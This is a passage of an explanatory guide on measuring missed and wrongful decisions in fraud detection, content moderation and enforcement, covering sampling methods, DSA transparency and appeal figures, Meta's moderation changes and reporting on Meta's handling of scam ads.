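The label for a missed fraud may arrive late. Manapat says disputes can take weeks or months, so Stripe left out about 60 days of recent payments when it trained and tested a model. But the label does arrive, and European law also requires payment companies to report fraud to the authorities. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* puts fraud on European cards at €1.3 billion in 2024, or 0.033% of the value of card payments. The report has chapters on fraud levels, types, authentication, losses and geography, but none on honest payments that banks declined.

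The figures for wrongful declines are much weaker. The consultancy Datos Insights estimates in *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) that they cost $213 billion worldwide in 2025, but it is promoting advice on how to reduce them. It plausibly suggests that they go unnoticed because many cardholders don't call the bank and instead use another card, which then becomes their usual one. Visa says in *Helping to maximize merchant success through authorization and fraud prevention* that US approval rates have fallen below 87%. This doesn't give us an error rate, because banks were right to make some of the declines.

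Stripe's article *How we built it*, written around 2023, says that the company's system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A million payments would then include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 wrongful blocks. A bank that counted only disputes would see the frauds it let through but none of the wrongful blocks.

A deployer can see an error without bearing its cost. According to Federal Reserve figures for large US debit card issuers, reported by PPC Land, banks' share of fraud losses fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3% in 2023, when merchants bore 49.9% and cardholders 21.8%. In a Kansas City Fed briefing, Hayashi (2026) found that in-person debit fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard fell as a share of spending between 2021 and 2023. Losses fell for banks and merchants but rose for cardholders by 0.8 cents per $100 spent.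 In Europe, customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, with national shares ranging from 12% to more than 87%. A bank may therefore have excellent records of missed fraud but little financial reason to prevent it. It may have a financial reason to reduce wrongful declines but lack records of them, in which case better measurement could be enough to change its behaviour.

Sometimes a deployer can see an error only in the totals. Visa, citing the *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*, says merchants now rank payment success rate and revenue as their top two payment measures. A shop that tracks its success rate may notice that a fraud filter has become too strict, even if it can't tell which declined customers were honest.

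Complaints don't capture every error, so successful appeals give only a minimum count. A company can also receive complaints and ignore them, as Meta reportedly did with many scam reports. Answering the fourth question therefore requires evidence, such as a change made to the system because of a complaint.

### Why precision is cheaper to measure than misses

To estimate a share from a random sample, a deployer needs roughly

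**n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²**

cases, where p is the expected share, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Suppose a social media platform expects a precision of 95%, and expects 0.29% of the posts it let pass to break its rules.

| | Precision | Rate of missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 95% | 0.29% |
| Margin of error | 2 points | 0.029 points, a tenth of the rate |
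| Calculation | 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² | 3.84 × 0.0029 × 0.9971 / 0.00029² |
| Cases to label | about 460 | about 132,000 |

At 30 seconds a case, the first job takes less than four hours and the second takes 1,100 hours. Only about 380 of the 132,000 posts are violations, and reviewers have to read all the others to find them. The comparison is a little unfair because the two estimates have different margins of error. Estimating the 5% share of wrongful flags to within a tenth of its value would take about 7,300 cases, which is still only one eighteenth as many as the second job.

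The platform can calculate its recall from these two results. Suppose it flagged 20,000 posts, 19,000 of them correctly, and let 10 million pass. If 0.29% of the posts it let pass were violations, it missed 29,000 and caught 19,000 out of 48,000, a recall of about 40%. The margin of error on the misses puts recall between 37% and 42%. A platform that labelled only its flagged posts could measure its precision but not its recall.

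When violations are this rare, even careful reviewers can distort the estimate. If they wrongly marked 3 in every 1,000 harmless posts as violations, the measured rate would double to about 0.59%. So a second reviewer should check every apparent violation, which is practical because there are so few.

Precision is easy to measure only if a reviewer can tell from the case itself whether the flag was right. Reviewers can often do this for a flagged post. For a payment flagged as fraud, the deployer may have to let the payment through and wait to see whether it was fraudulent. At 95% precision, collecting 460 labels this way would allow about 437 fraudulent payments.

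### Let a few flagged cases through

Stripe deliberately let through a random sample of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. In Manapat's worked example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50. Stripe blocks 95,000 of those and lets the other 5,000 through at random. Of the 5,000, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so precision is about 80%.

Each released payment represents 20, so the 100,000 high-scoring payments contained roughly 80,000 frauds and 20,000 honest payments. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through. The model therefore flagged about 80,000 of the 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. Without the release, the company could not have estimated how many high-scoring payments were honest. When the company retrains the model, it counts each released payment 20 times to make up for the high-scoring payments missing from the data.

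Releasing the same share of payments at every score wastes money on near-certain frauds. Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least sure, and very few at the highest scores. Stripe then weights each released payment by one divided by its chance of release. But a payment with a one in 10,000 chance counts 10,000 times, and such payments made Stripe's early estimates vary widely. Fraudsters also retry the same card, so the company has to release or block a whole checkout session, not single attempts.

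Manapat imagines a company budgeting $10,000 a month for fraud that it deliberately allows. Shops often have to return the money when a cardholder disputes a payment, so an overseer should ask whether the company compensates them for losses from its experiment. Lending experiments can be expensive too. Monedo's 1,967 random loans included about 530 more bad ones than the same number of ordinary loans would have.

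A lender can try to learn more from each risky loan. *Active Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2021) compares random approval with methods that pick the rejected applicants whose outcomes should improve the model most. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) shows that in a simple case where all applicants look alike, the best policy is to accept more readily at first and become stricter as repayment outcomes accumulate. A new lender that cautiously starts strict and plans to relax later does the reverse, and so collects few of the outcomes that could justify relaxing.

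### Review cases that the system let pass

Reviewing random unflagged posts exposes nobody to extra harm, because the platform has already let them through. It mainly requires labour, which *stratified sampling* can reduce. The platform divides the posts into groups by score, samples the riskier groups more heavily, and weights the results by the size of each group.

Suppose 500,000 of the 10 million unflagged posts scored just below the threshold and contain 24,000 of the 29,000 missed violations. The best split of the sample takes about 16,000 posts from this group and 32,000 from the rest. That gives the same margin of error with 48,000 posts instead of 132,000.

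Most of the sample still comes from the low-scoring posts. A platform that skipped them would save two thirds of the remaining work but overlook 5,000 violations, including those its model was confidently wrong about. People reviewing a random sample may also miss the model's errors if they know its score and trust it, so the platform should hide the score from them.

### When random release is unacceptable

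No court would free dangerous defendants at random to test a model. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that standard statistical corrections also fail here because they need every kind of case to have some chance of producing a label, and some defendants aren't eligible for bail. It proposes using experts' agreement instead, so that when they consistently reject a certain kind of case, the model treats the missing outcome as bad. This avoids the need for an experiment, but if the experts share a mistaken belief, the method treats that belief as fact.

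Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges in a method called *contraction*. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, since the outcomes of those cases are known. The algorithm removes those it rates riskiest until it releases the same share of defendants as a stricter judge. The researchers then compare how many of the algorithm's releases and how many of the judge's failed to appear. This works best if courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. A deployer with several human reviewers could do something similar if some are noticeably more lenient than others. The method can't reveal anything about people whom even the most lenient reviewer rejects.

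Judges may also have seen things that aren't in the data, such as a defendant's behaviour in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then support only a range of possible results, and that a single figure requires further assumptions. Valdrighi and colleagues also use ranges. They set a lower and an upper limit on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and train the model against the worst case within those limits. In a lending simulation, the model performed nearly as well as one that had every label. The worst-case guarantee holds only if the true chances fall within the limits, and a lender that has never approved anyone like the rejected applicants has little basis for setting narrow limits.

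## Read transparency reports and appeal figures

An overseer outside the company can't let blocked payments through or draw a random sample of posts, so they have to rely on the figures the deployer publishes. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) largely determines which figures online platforms publish. These figures cover wrongful removals in far more detail than missed violations, and a high score sometimes results from an unusual choice of cases.

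### What platforms have to publish

Article 17 of the Act requires a platform to write a *statement of reasons* each time it restricts something as illegal or as a breach of its terms. Each statement gives the grounds for the decision and the part software played in it. The platform must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database. A platform writes no statement when it wrongly leaves a post up, so the database contains no misses.

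Platforms also publish transparency reports with totals once a year, or twice a year if they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission, these reports should include the amount of content removed and the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. The largest platforms must break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. The reports also give the outcomes of complaints. A user can contest a decision inside the platform (Article 20) and then take it to an independent dispute body (Article 21).

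Each company used to choose its own format. A common template applied from July 2025, and the first reports to use it covered the second half of that year and came out by the end of February 2026. Under the template, companies are asked to report precision and recall as well as accuracy. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) points out that the template also uses the same content categories as the database, so outsiders can check one against the other.

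In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than laws on illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The platform therefore writes the rules, applies them and reports how often it applied them correctly.

### Why 99.95% accuracy can hide half the violations

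Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected all 630 million statements of reasons that eight large social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025, along with the platforms' first reports on the new template. Facebook reported accuracy that rounds to 100%, precision of 96% and recall of 52%.

These three figures are compatible. Suppose Facebook's systems check a million posts, and 0.1% of them break the rules. (The prevalence is invented, the precision and recall are Facebook's.)

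| | System flags | System lets pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts | 22 | 998,978 | 999,000 |

The system makes 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so it is 99.95% accurate, even though it misses nearly half the violations. A system that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, and one that caught every violation with the same precision would be just under 100% accurate. The accuracy of a useless system and an excellent one therefore differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

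### Work out which cases the platform tested

YouTube's figures look much worse than Facebook's. It reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements but only 0.15% for content that users post, which would mean that its automated systems miss about 998 of every thousand violations in that content. The gap alone doesn't prove that Google, which owns YouTube, polices the part of the site that earns money and neglects the rest.

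That conclusion holds only if both figures use the same definition of recall, and Trujillo and colleagues list the values without the platforms' definitions. Recall is the share of violations caught within some set of cases. If the set contains every post, violations that nobody noticed count as misses. If it contains only posts that software or users had already flagged for review, those misses are left out and recall will look far better.

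The published rates themselves give a clue about the set. Call accuracy A, precision P and recall R. For every violation in the set, the system makes (1 − R) misses and R × (1 − P) / P false positives. Together these have to account for the share of wrong decisions, 1 − A. So the share of violations in the set is

**(1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P]**

For TikTok this gives 0.082 / (0.062 + 0.023), or about 96%. The same calculation for the other platforms gives very different results.

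| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | roughly 7% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about three quarters |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
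| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

If TikTok's three rates describe one set of videos, 96% of that set broke its rules. That share is far too high for TikTok as a whole, so TikTok almost certainly measured the rates on videos that had already been singled out in some way. In that case, its recall of 94% can't be compared with Facebook's 52%, and Facebook may simply have used a harder test. YouTube's two figures can't be compared with each other either, because violations make up about 1% of one set and more than half of the other.

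Snapchat's reported accuracy is too low for all its rates to come from the same data. With a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, its accuracy would have to be at least 88%. Snapchat measured by country, so it may have averaged separate results. Other platforms may have done the same, so the last column is only a warning sign.

A recall of 0.15% is so low that it may not mean the detector is failing. Google might, for example, be counting only the violations that software removed without human involvement, as a share of all the violations the company found, but this is a guess. The definition should be in the explanatory text of each platform's report, and anyone who wants to argue about incentives needs to read it first. It should specify which items were tested, who decided the right answers, and whether a violation counts as a miss if the software let it pass but a person later caught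 it.

Overall rates can also hide poor performance in particular languages. Only Facebook and Instagram reported rates for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, which are a poor substitute in countries where people post in several languages.

### Compare the two channels

The database and the reports should match on how often a platform acted. Trujillo and colleagues compared the actions platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

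| | Statements in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| YouTube, ads | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

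For Facebook, Instagram and YouTube's advertising business, the number of actions in the transparency report is close to the number in the database. For YouTube's user content, the report contains about 176 times as many actions as the database. Outsiders can't examine a decision that is missing from the database, though the user may still have received an explanation.

The two channels are also inconsistent about automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as manual, which the researchers find implausible because it had acted on almost every item the day the item appeared. An overseer can't tell from records like these whether software or a person made a certain kind of mistake.

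None of this shows that a company is hiding errors. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that different teams prepare the two sets of figures and interpret the same rules differently. X had the worst database records of the eight and some of the best reports. An analyst should therefore compare the totals before using the database to study what a platform removes. Using it would be reasonable for Facebook, but for Snapchat or LinkedIn it contains about 4% of the actions.

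### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

According to the European Commission, users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the DSA took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The Commission presents this as a success for users' rights, and it is for the users who won their appeals. But users choose which decisions to contest, so this figure can't show whether platforms are wrong 30% of the time overall.

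Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly, so its error rate is 5%. Twenty of the wronged users appeal, and so do 19 users whose posts broke the rules. A reviewer who makes no mistakes reverses 20 of the 39 decisions, or 51%. Suppose the platform then makes appealing easier, and 30 wronged users appeal along with 120 users whose posts broke the rules. The reviewer now reverses 30 of 150 decisions, or 20%. The reversal rate has fallen by more than half, even though the error rate is still 5% and ten more people got their posts back.

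In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the complaint figures from the new template for the second half of 2025. The very large platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Maynard calls this the nearest thing in the DSA to a self-graded error rate. Precision is surely nearer, since it is measured on a sample of the platform's decisions rather than only those that people complained about.

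The differences between companies also make Maynard's reading hard to accept. The clothing marketplace SHEIN reversed 93.5% of contested decisions, while YouTube reversed 9.6%. If these were error rates, SHEIN would be wrong nearly every time it acted. More plausibly, its sellers complain mainly when they can show that a product is fine. Some reversals don't correct a mistake. Meta, for example, says it also restores content when circumstances change.

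A low reversal rate is no easier to interpret. YouTube's may be low because many complaints are hopeless, and it suspended users about 1.5 million times for filing manifestly unfounded ones. But the threat of suspension could also deter people with good cases, and a platform reluctant to overturn its own decisions would also report few reversals. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose their outcomes.

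The number of reversals is often more useful than the rate. TikTok reversed 46.2% of 15.4 million contested decisions, or about 7.1 million. It reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative in the same period, so the reversals equal roughly 2.8% of that total. If TikTok's stated precision of 97.6% applied to all those actions, 2.4% of them, or 6.2 million, would be wrongful, fewer than it reversed. The two totals don't cover quite the same decisions, since precision describes automated moderation and people can also complain when a platform rejects their report. Still, an overseer could reasonably ask TikTok to explain the difference.

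Appeal figures also depend on who or what reviews the appeals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lose a Facebook or Instagram account by mistake can often appeal only to another AI system. If the second system resembles the first, it may repeat the mistake, and the company will then record the wrongful ban as a correct decision.

Meta's appeal figures may soon change for reasons unrelated to its error rate. Under commitments that the Commission made binding on 30 November 2026, Meta will let users explain an appeal in a text box and attach up to three files. Users will also be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Meta has four months to comply. More people will probably complain about both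 kinds of error, so figures from before and after the change won't be comparable. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) calls the improvements superficial and lists wrongful account suspensions among the unsolved problems.

### Disputes about removals and about misses

Complaint figures usually cover content that a platform removed. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body under Article 21, also takes cases about content that a platform left up, so its results cover both kinds of error. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* describes more than 10,200 decisions. Experts compare the content with the platform's own rules and uphold or overturn what the platform did.

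| What the user disputed | Decisions | Content reviewed | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | nearly 1,800 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left content up | more than 3,200 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | more than 5,000 eligible disputes | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The Centre decided 72% of all cases by default. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user without having seen it. Such a ruling doesn't show whether the platform was right. Users won 59% of the cases the Centre reviewed, but including the defaults would raise that figure to 88%.

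Maynard found that dispute bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5% of 7,770 cases in the second half of 2025. He suggested that stronger cases might be more likely to reach this stage, or that platforms might judge their own decisions too leniently. Default decisions are another explanation, and probably an important one because they are so common at the Appeals Centre.

The table also shows that platforms control the evidence more in some disputes than in others. When a platform leaves a post up, the Centre can follow the user's link and look at it without the platform's help. When a platform removes a post or closes an account, only the platform still has the content. The Centre reviewed about two thirds of the disputes it decided about content left up, a third of those about removals and under 3% of the eligible ones about accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over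 4,600 account disputes. According to the Centre, platforms sometimes say they can't find it. Outsiders can therefore check a miss far more easily than a wrongful ban. The 35% for accounts is based on the few cases in which a platform sent the material, and if platforms send it more readily when they are confident of winning, the true share is higher.

The 63% and 52% rates also depend on who brings the disputes and what they are about, so they don't show that platforms are worse at catching violations than at sparing harmless posts. Disputes about removals come from users who want their own posts back, while many disputes about misses come from organisations that search for violations and collect them. Three such groups account for more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 reviewed cases, and the Centre agreed with them 68% of the time. Without them the rate would be about 58%. Subject matter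 has an even larger effect. The Centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up suspected hate speech but only 31% for misinformation, and hate speech made up two thirds of the reviewed cases. If campaigners had concentrated on misinformation, the 63% figure could have been half as high.

Davies wrote in *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* that these results show platforms are "systematically failing" to enforce their hate speech rules. About 1,400 selected disputes can't establish how often enforcement fails across billions of posts, but they can point to places where it fails repeatedly, which may be more useful. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed disputes, most of them about hate speech in Slovak that had escaped automated filters or that the platforms had never assessed. A regulator could follow up by asking each platform for its recall in Slovak.

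Winning a dispute often changes nothing, because the Centre's decisions aren't binding. It sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. An overseer should therefore ask how many decisions were overturned and how many of those errors the platforms then corrected.

### Meta's change of January 2025

A single report covers one period, so seeing change requires comparing several. Meta's reports since January 2025 cover a time when the company was openly trying to reduce one kind of error. It announced that its automated systems would keep looking for illegal content and severe violations, but that it would rely more on user reports for milder ones. As described earlier, mistakes in the United States halved within about a quarter, while bullying and violent content became slightly more common on Facebook.

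By the summer the reduction had passed 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). SMEX, a digital rights group, had already objected that the first improvement came partly from looking for fewer violations. Meta did report that in the first quarter it acted on less content across a range of policy areas and found a smaller share of it before users did.

How much of the 75% drop in mistakes came from removing less content depends on precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta estimated that one or two in ten removals were wrong, so suppose the US rate started at 15%. If precision then rose from 85% to 91%, Meta would also have had to remove 58% less content for mistakes to fall by 75%. If precision rose to 96%, a 6% cut in removals would have been enough. Meta's later precision figures are global, so they don't settle the question for the US.

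Those figures first appeared in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which gave a precision of more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 they were around 91% and 92%. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers relabel a sample of the items the company acted on, and that the measure covers the majority of enforcement actions. Under the DSA, however, Meta reported a precision of 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram in the second half of 2025. For Instagram, this means that 3% of removals were wrong by the DSA measure and up to 13% by the other. Both may be correct, because the DSA figures describe automated systems in the EU and the others describe most enforcement worldwide, including decisions by people, so anyone quoting a figure should say which measure it comes from.

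Meta reports misses as prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating content. Prevalence has changed most for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
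| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The reported level of violent content has roughly tripled. The increase in the second quarter of 2025 is the clearest evidence of a trade-off, because Meta attributed it to its effort to reduce mistakes and said it had taken steps to limit the damage. Later figures are hard to use because the labels changed. If the new labels are more accurate, the old figures were too low and Meta had been missing more violent content than it knew. Meta lowered the level at the end of 2025 by adjusting its technology, which suggests that at least part of it was within the company's control.

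Meta announced in March 2026 that AI tools would help measure prevalence from its next report onwards. In that report, which is the latest, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The improvement may well be real, but if similar models now find violations and also help count the ones that remain, they could miss the same posts at both stages. A sample that people label without AI help would show whether this is happening.

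Critics have also used data other than Meta's own figures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter moderation, examined nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at members of Congress. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled from the six months before the change to the six months after, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, blames the new approach and links it to Meta's efforts to please the Trump administration.

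This doesn't contradict Meta's claim that prevalence held steady in most areas. Threats against 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, and they could multiply without noticeably changing an average over all views. Prevalence also excludes posts that Meta's looser rules now permit. But the months after January 2025 were also the first months of a new presidency, and anger at politicians may have grown everywhere. Counting the same kind of comments on a platform that hadn't changed its rules would help separate the two causes.

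Meta says it is trying to balance overly narrow enforcement against overly broad enforcement. Its reports provide good evidence that it reduced wrongful removals, and Meta concedes in them that this let through some additional violent content. The reports don't include the number of additional misses Meta accepted for each wrongful removal it avoided, which readers would need to work out how it weighs the two errors.

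### A checklist for reading a report

1. Find the unit and the rule. Posts, views and accounts give different rates, and a platform that permits more will report fewer violations.
2. Look for a measure of misses. Precision and reversals of removals describe only false positives, and misses cost far more to measure, so platforms may leave them out.
3. Calculate the share of violations that accuracy, precision and recall imply. If it is much higher than anyone would expect among ordinary posts, don't treat the recall as a rate for the whole platform.
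4. Compare totals that should match, such as the statements in the database and the actions in the report.
5. For every reversal rate, ask who could complain, who did, who decided, and how many cases ended by default. Then ask how many reversals the platform carried out.
6. When a company announces fewer mistakes, check whether it also took fewer actions.
7. Before comparing two periods, look for changes in the rules, the complaint form, the labelling and the measuring tools.

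## Check whether profitable customers are treated more leniently

The error rates in a transparency report are averages, which can hide selective enforcement in favour of large customers. Small customers are far more numerous, so they largely determine the published precision. Detecting selective enforcement requires data on individual decisions. Economists have had such data on public authorities for decades, and speeding tickets are one of the best examples.

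### Speeding tickets and town budgets

In Massachusetts, an officer who stops a speeding driver can issue a fine or a warning, which has no consequences. The town keeps half of each fine. Makowsky and Stratmann examined speeding stops outside Boston in April and May 2001 in *Political Economy at Any Speed* (2007). Officers fined 51% of the drivers from out of town and 30% of the local ones.

That gap could have arisen without towns seeking money, if visitors drove faster or officers knew the locals. But among drivers with similar speeds and characteristics, local officers were about 10 percentage points more likely to fine someone from another Massachusetts town than a resident, and 20 points more likely to fine someone from another state. The gap also persisted in municipalities with more than 50,000 people, where an officer is less likely to recognise the driver.

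Town budgets provide a more direct test. State law caps how much a town can raise through property tax unless local voters approve more. In towns where voters had refused, the chance of a fine was about 28 percentage points higher for out-of-town drivers. State troopers stop drivers in the same towns but work for the state, so a town's budget gives them no reason to write more tickets, and they reacted much less to the failed votes. The difference between troopers and local officers is significant only at the 10% level, so the comparison is suggestive.

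Some of the unequal treatment had another cause. Both local officers and troopers were more likely to fine drivers who lived farther from the court where they could contest the ticket. An officer may have to attend court if a driver appeals, so officers were probably saving themselves work by fining drivers who were less likely to appeal. A deployer could likewise be stricter with people who find it hard to appeal, even if it earns nothing from them.

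Tourism offers the closest parallel to a platform that spares its best customers. Towns with more hospitality jobs fined fewer drivers, particularly those from out of state, perhaps because visitors who get fined may not come back. This finding is based on only about 15% of the stops and is statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

Elections can affect enforcement as well as money. *Playing politics with traffic fines* (2025) found that California counties collect 9% less in traffic fines per resident in years when the sheriff is up for election, which suggests that sheriffs give up revenue to win votes. Garrett and Wagner (2009), in *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror*, found that tickets increase when local revenue falls but don't drop significantly when it recovers. An overseer who looks only at a period of recovering revenue could wrongly conclude that revenue never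 mattered.

A revenue motive doesn't make enforcement harmful, either. Makowsky and Stratmann's *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (2008) uses data from over 300 towns to show that the extra tickets written by towns short of money reduced crashes and injuries. In *Policing for Profit*'s model, giving towns a larger share of fines makes officers work harder and drivers behave better, so the number of tickets may go up or down. Counting enforcement actions may therefore reveal little about incentives, and whether a deployer profits from a decision doesn't settle whether the decision does damage.

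### What Reuters found at Meta

In late 2025, the Reuters reporters Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham described internal Meta documents about scam advertising in a series that The Pulitzer Prizes have republished in full. In one document, staff estimated that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. According to another, those ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

| According to the documents | Meta's reply |
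|---|---|
| About 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. | The estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads. Meta gave no corrected figure. |
| Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. | No specific reply. |
| Likely scammers below 95% paid more for their ads. | This makes them less competitive. Tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. |
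| Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud. Some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. | No specific reply. |
| In the first half of 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. |
| Flagged ads from top partner agencies in China stayed up until a person reviewed them. | No specific reply on the delay. Over 18 months, Meta blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners, usually before users saw them. |
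| Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with higher legal risk. Its leaders chose to act only when regulation was imminent. | Acting only when forced is not company policy. |
| Meta disbanded its China anti-scam team after the team had halved the problem. | The team was always temporary, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. |
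| Meta followed a "playbook" to delay mandatory identity checks on advertisers. | Meta denies stalling regulators and says identity checks are only one tool among many. |

Meta called the documents a selective view of its work and told Reuters that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The drop is good evidence of fewer scam ads only if users kept reporting them as readily as before, and some may have stopped after Meta failed to act on their reports. In 2023, staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports that users filed each week about fraudulent messages.

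*Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Meta proactively detected and disabled over 99% of the reseller-linked ad accounts found to be breaking its fraud rules. This is another favourable figure, but it excludes every account that nobody caught, so it has the same weakness as recall measured only on flagged posts.

### Did large advertisers get more chances?

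The gap between eight flags and 500 strikes doesn't by itself show that profitable advertisers are treated more leniently, because an advertiser that runs more ads can collect more strikes even if it breaks the rules less often. For example, eight violations in 100 ads is a rate of 8%, while 500 in 100,000 is 0.5%. The two figures may also cover different kinds of violation. Strikes per thousand ads would be a fairer comparison, but Reuters doesn't report that rate.

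The case of Beijing Tengze Technology, which was one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, avoids this problem. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke Meta's rules against deceptive practices, yet kept it as a customer and charged it more. Meta says it later cut ties, but doesn't give a date. The company's size doesn't explain a violation rate above 50%, though one advertiser can't establish a general practice.

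Meta's delayed ad removals in China, which it calls "mistake prevention", have a legitimate purpose because a human check can spare honest ads. This protection makes most sense for advertisers with good records, but Meta calculated that about 19% of its Chinese advertising revenue came from scams and other banned ads, almost twice the share it estimated for the whole company. The human check could take days or never happen, and staff noted that scammers could reach huge audiences in the meantime.

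In May 2025, Meta staff examined 800 accounts that had run $28 million of violating ads in a month. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts with partner protection. Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through these partners, so that share doesn't show that protected accounts behaved worse. The stronger evidence is that a colleague said no to punishing the partners because "the revenue impact is too high". The team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the monthly total, but wanted to check first that growth staff wouldn't object. Meta told Reuters that the numbers weren't final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

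Technical limits don't explain the whole pattern in China. During the second half of 2024, the special team cut the share of revenue from banned ads from 19% to 9%. After Meta disbanded the team and readmitted some agencies, the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Scammers might have found new tricks in those months, but Meta had already shown it could keep the share much lower. Lazarus quotes Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity operations, as suggesting that a company can drop the partners with the worst violation rates.

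Meta also prioritized some victims over others. In 2022 it classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters posing as celebrities or big brands. These scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers, who matter to Meta's revenue. Ordinary people who lost money to other scams had less influence over the company.

If the revenue limit worked as the documents describe, it counted money lost from blocking both scam ads and honest ads that Meta mistook for scams. Banning a large scammer would therefore use up the vetting team's allowance as quickly as banning an honest company with the same ad budget. The $135 million limit was less than 4% of what Meta earned in six months from scam ads with higher legal risk.

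Meta's claim that the limit wasn't firm has some support. The company planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a much larger cut than 0.15%. But the two figures could be compatible, because when Meta removes a scam ad, another advertiser buys the space, which replaces part of the lost revenue.

### Charging likely scammers more

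Besides banning an advertiser or letting it pass, Meta added a third action, which it called "penalty bids". Advertisers compete for space in auctions, and Meta makes a likely scammer below the 95% threshold pay more to win.

A simplified auction shows how this affects scams and revenue. Suppose the winner pays just enough to beat the next bid, and the platform counts a suspected scammer's bid at 80% of its value. (The numbers are invented.)

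| Bids | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
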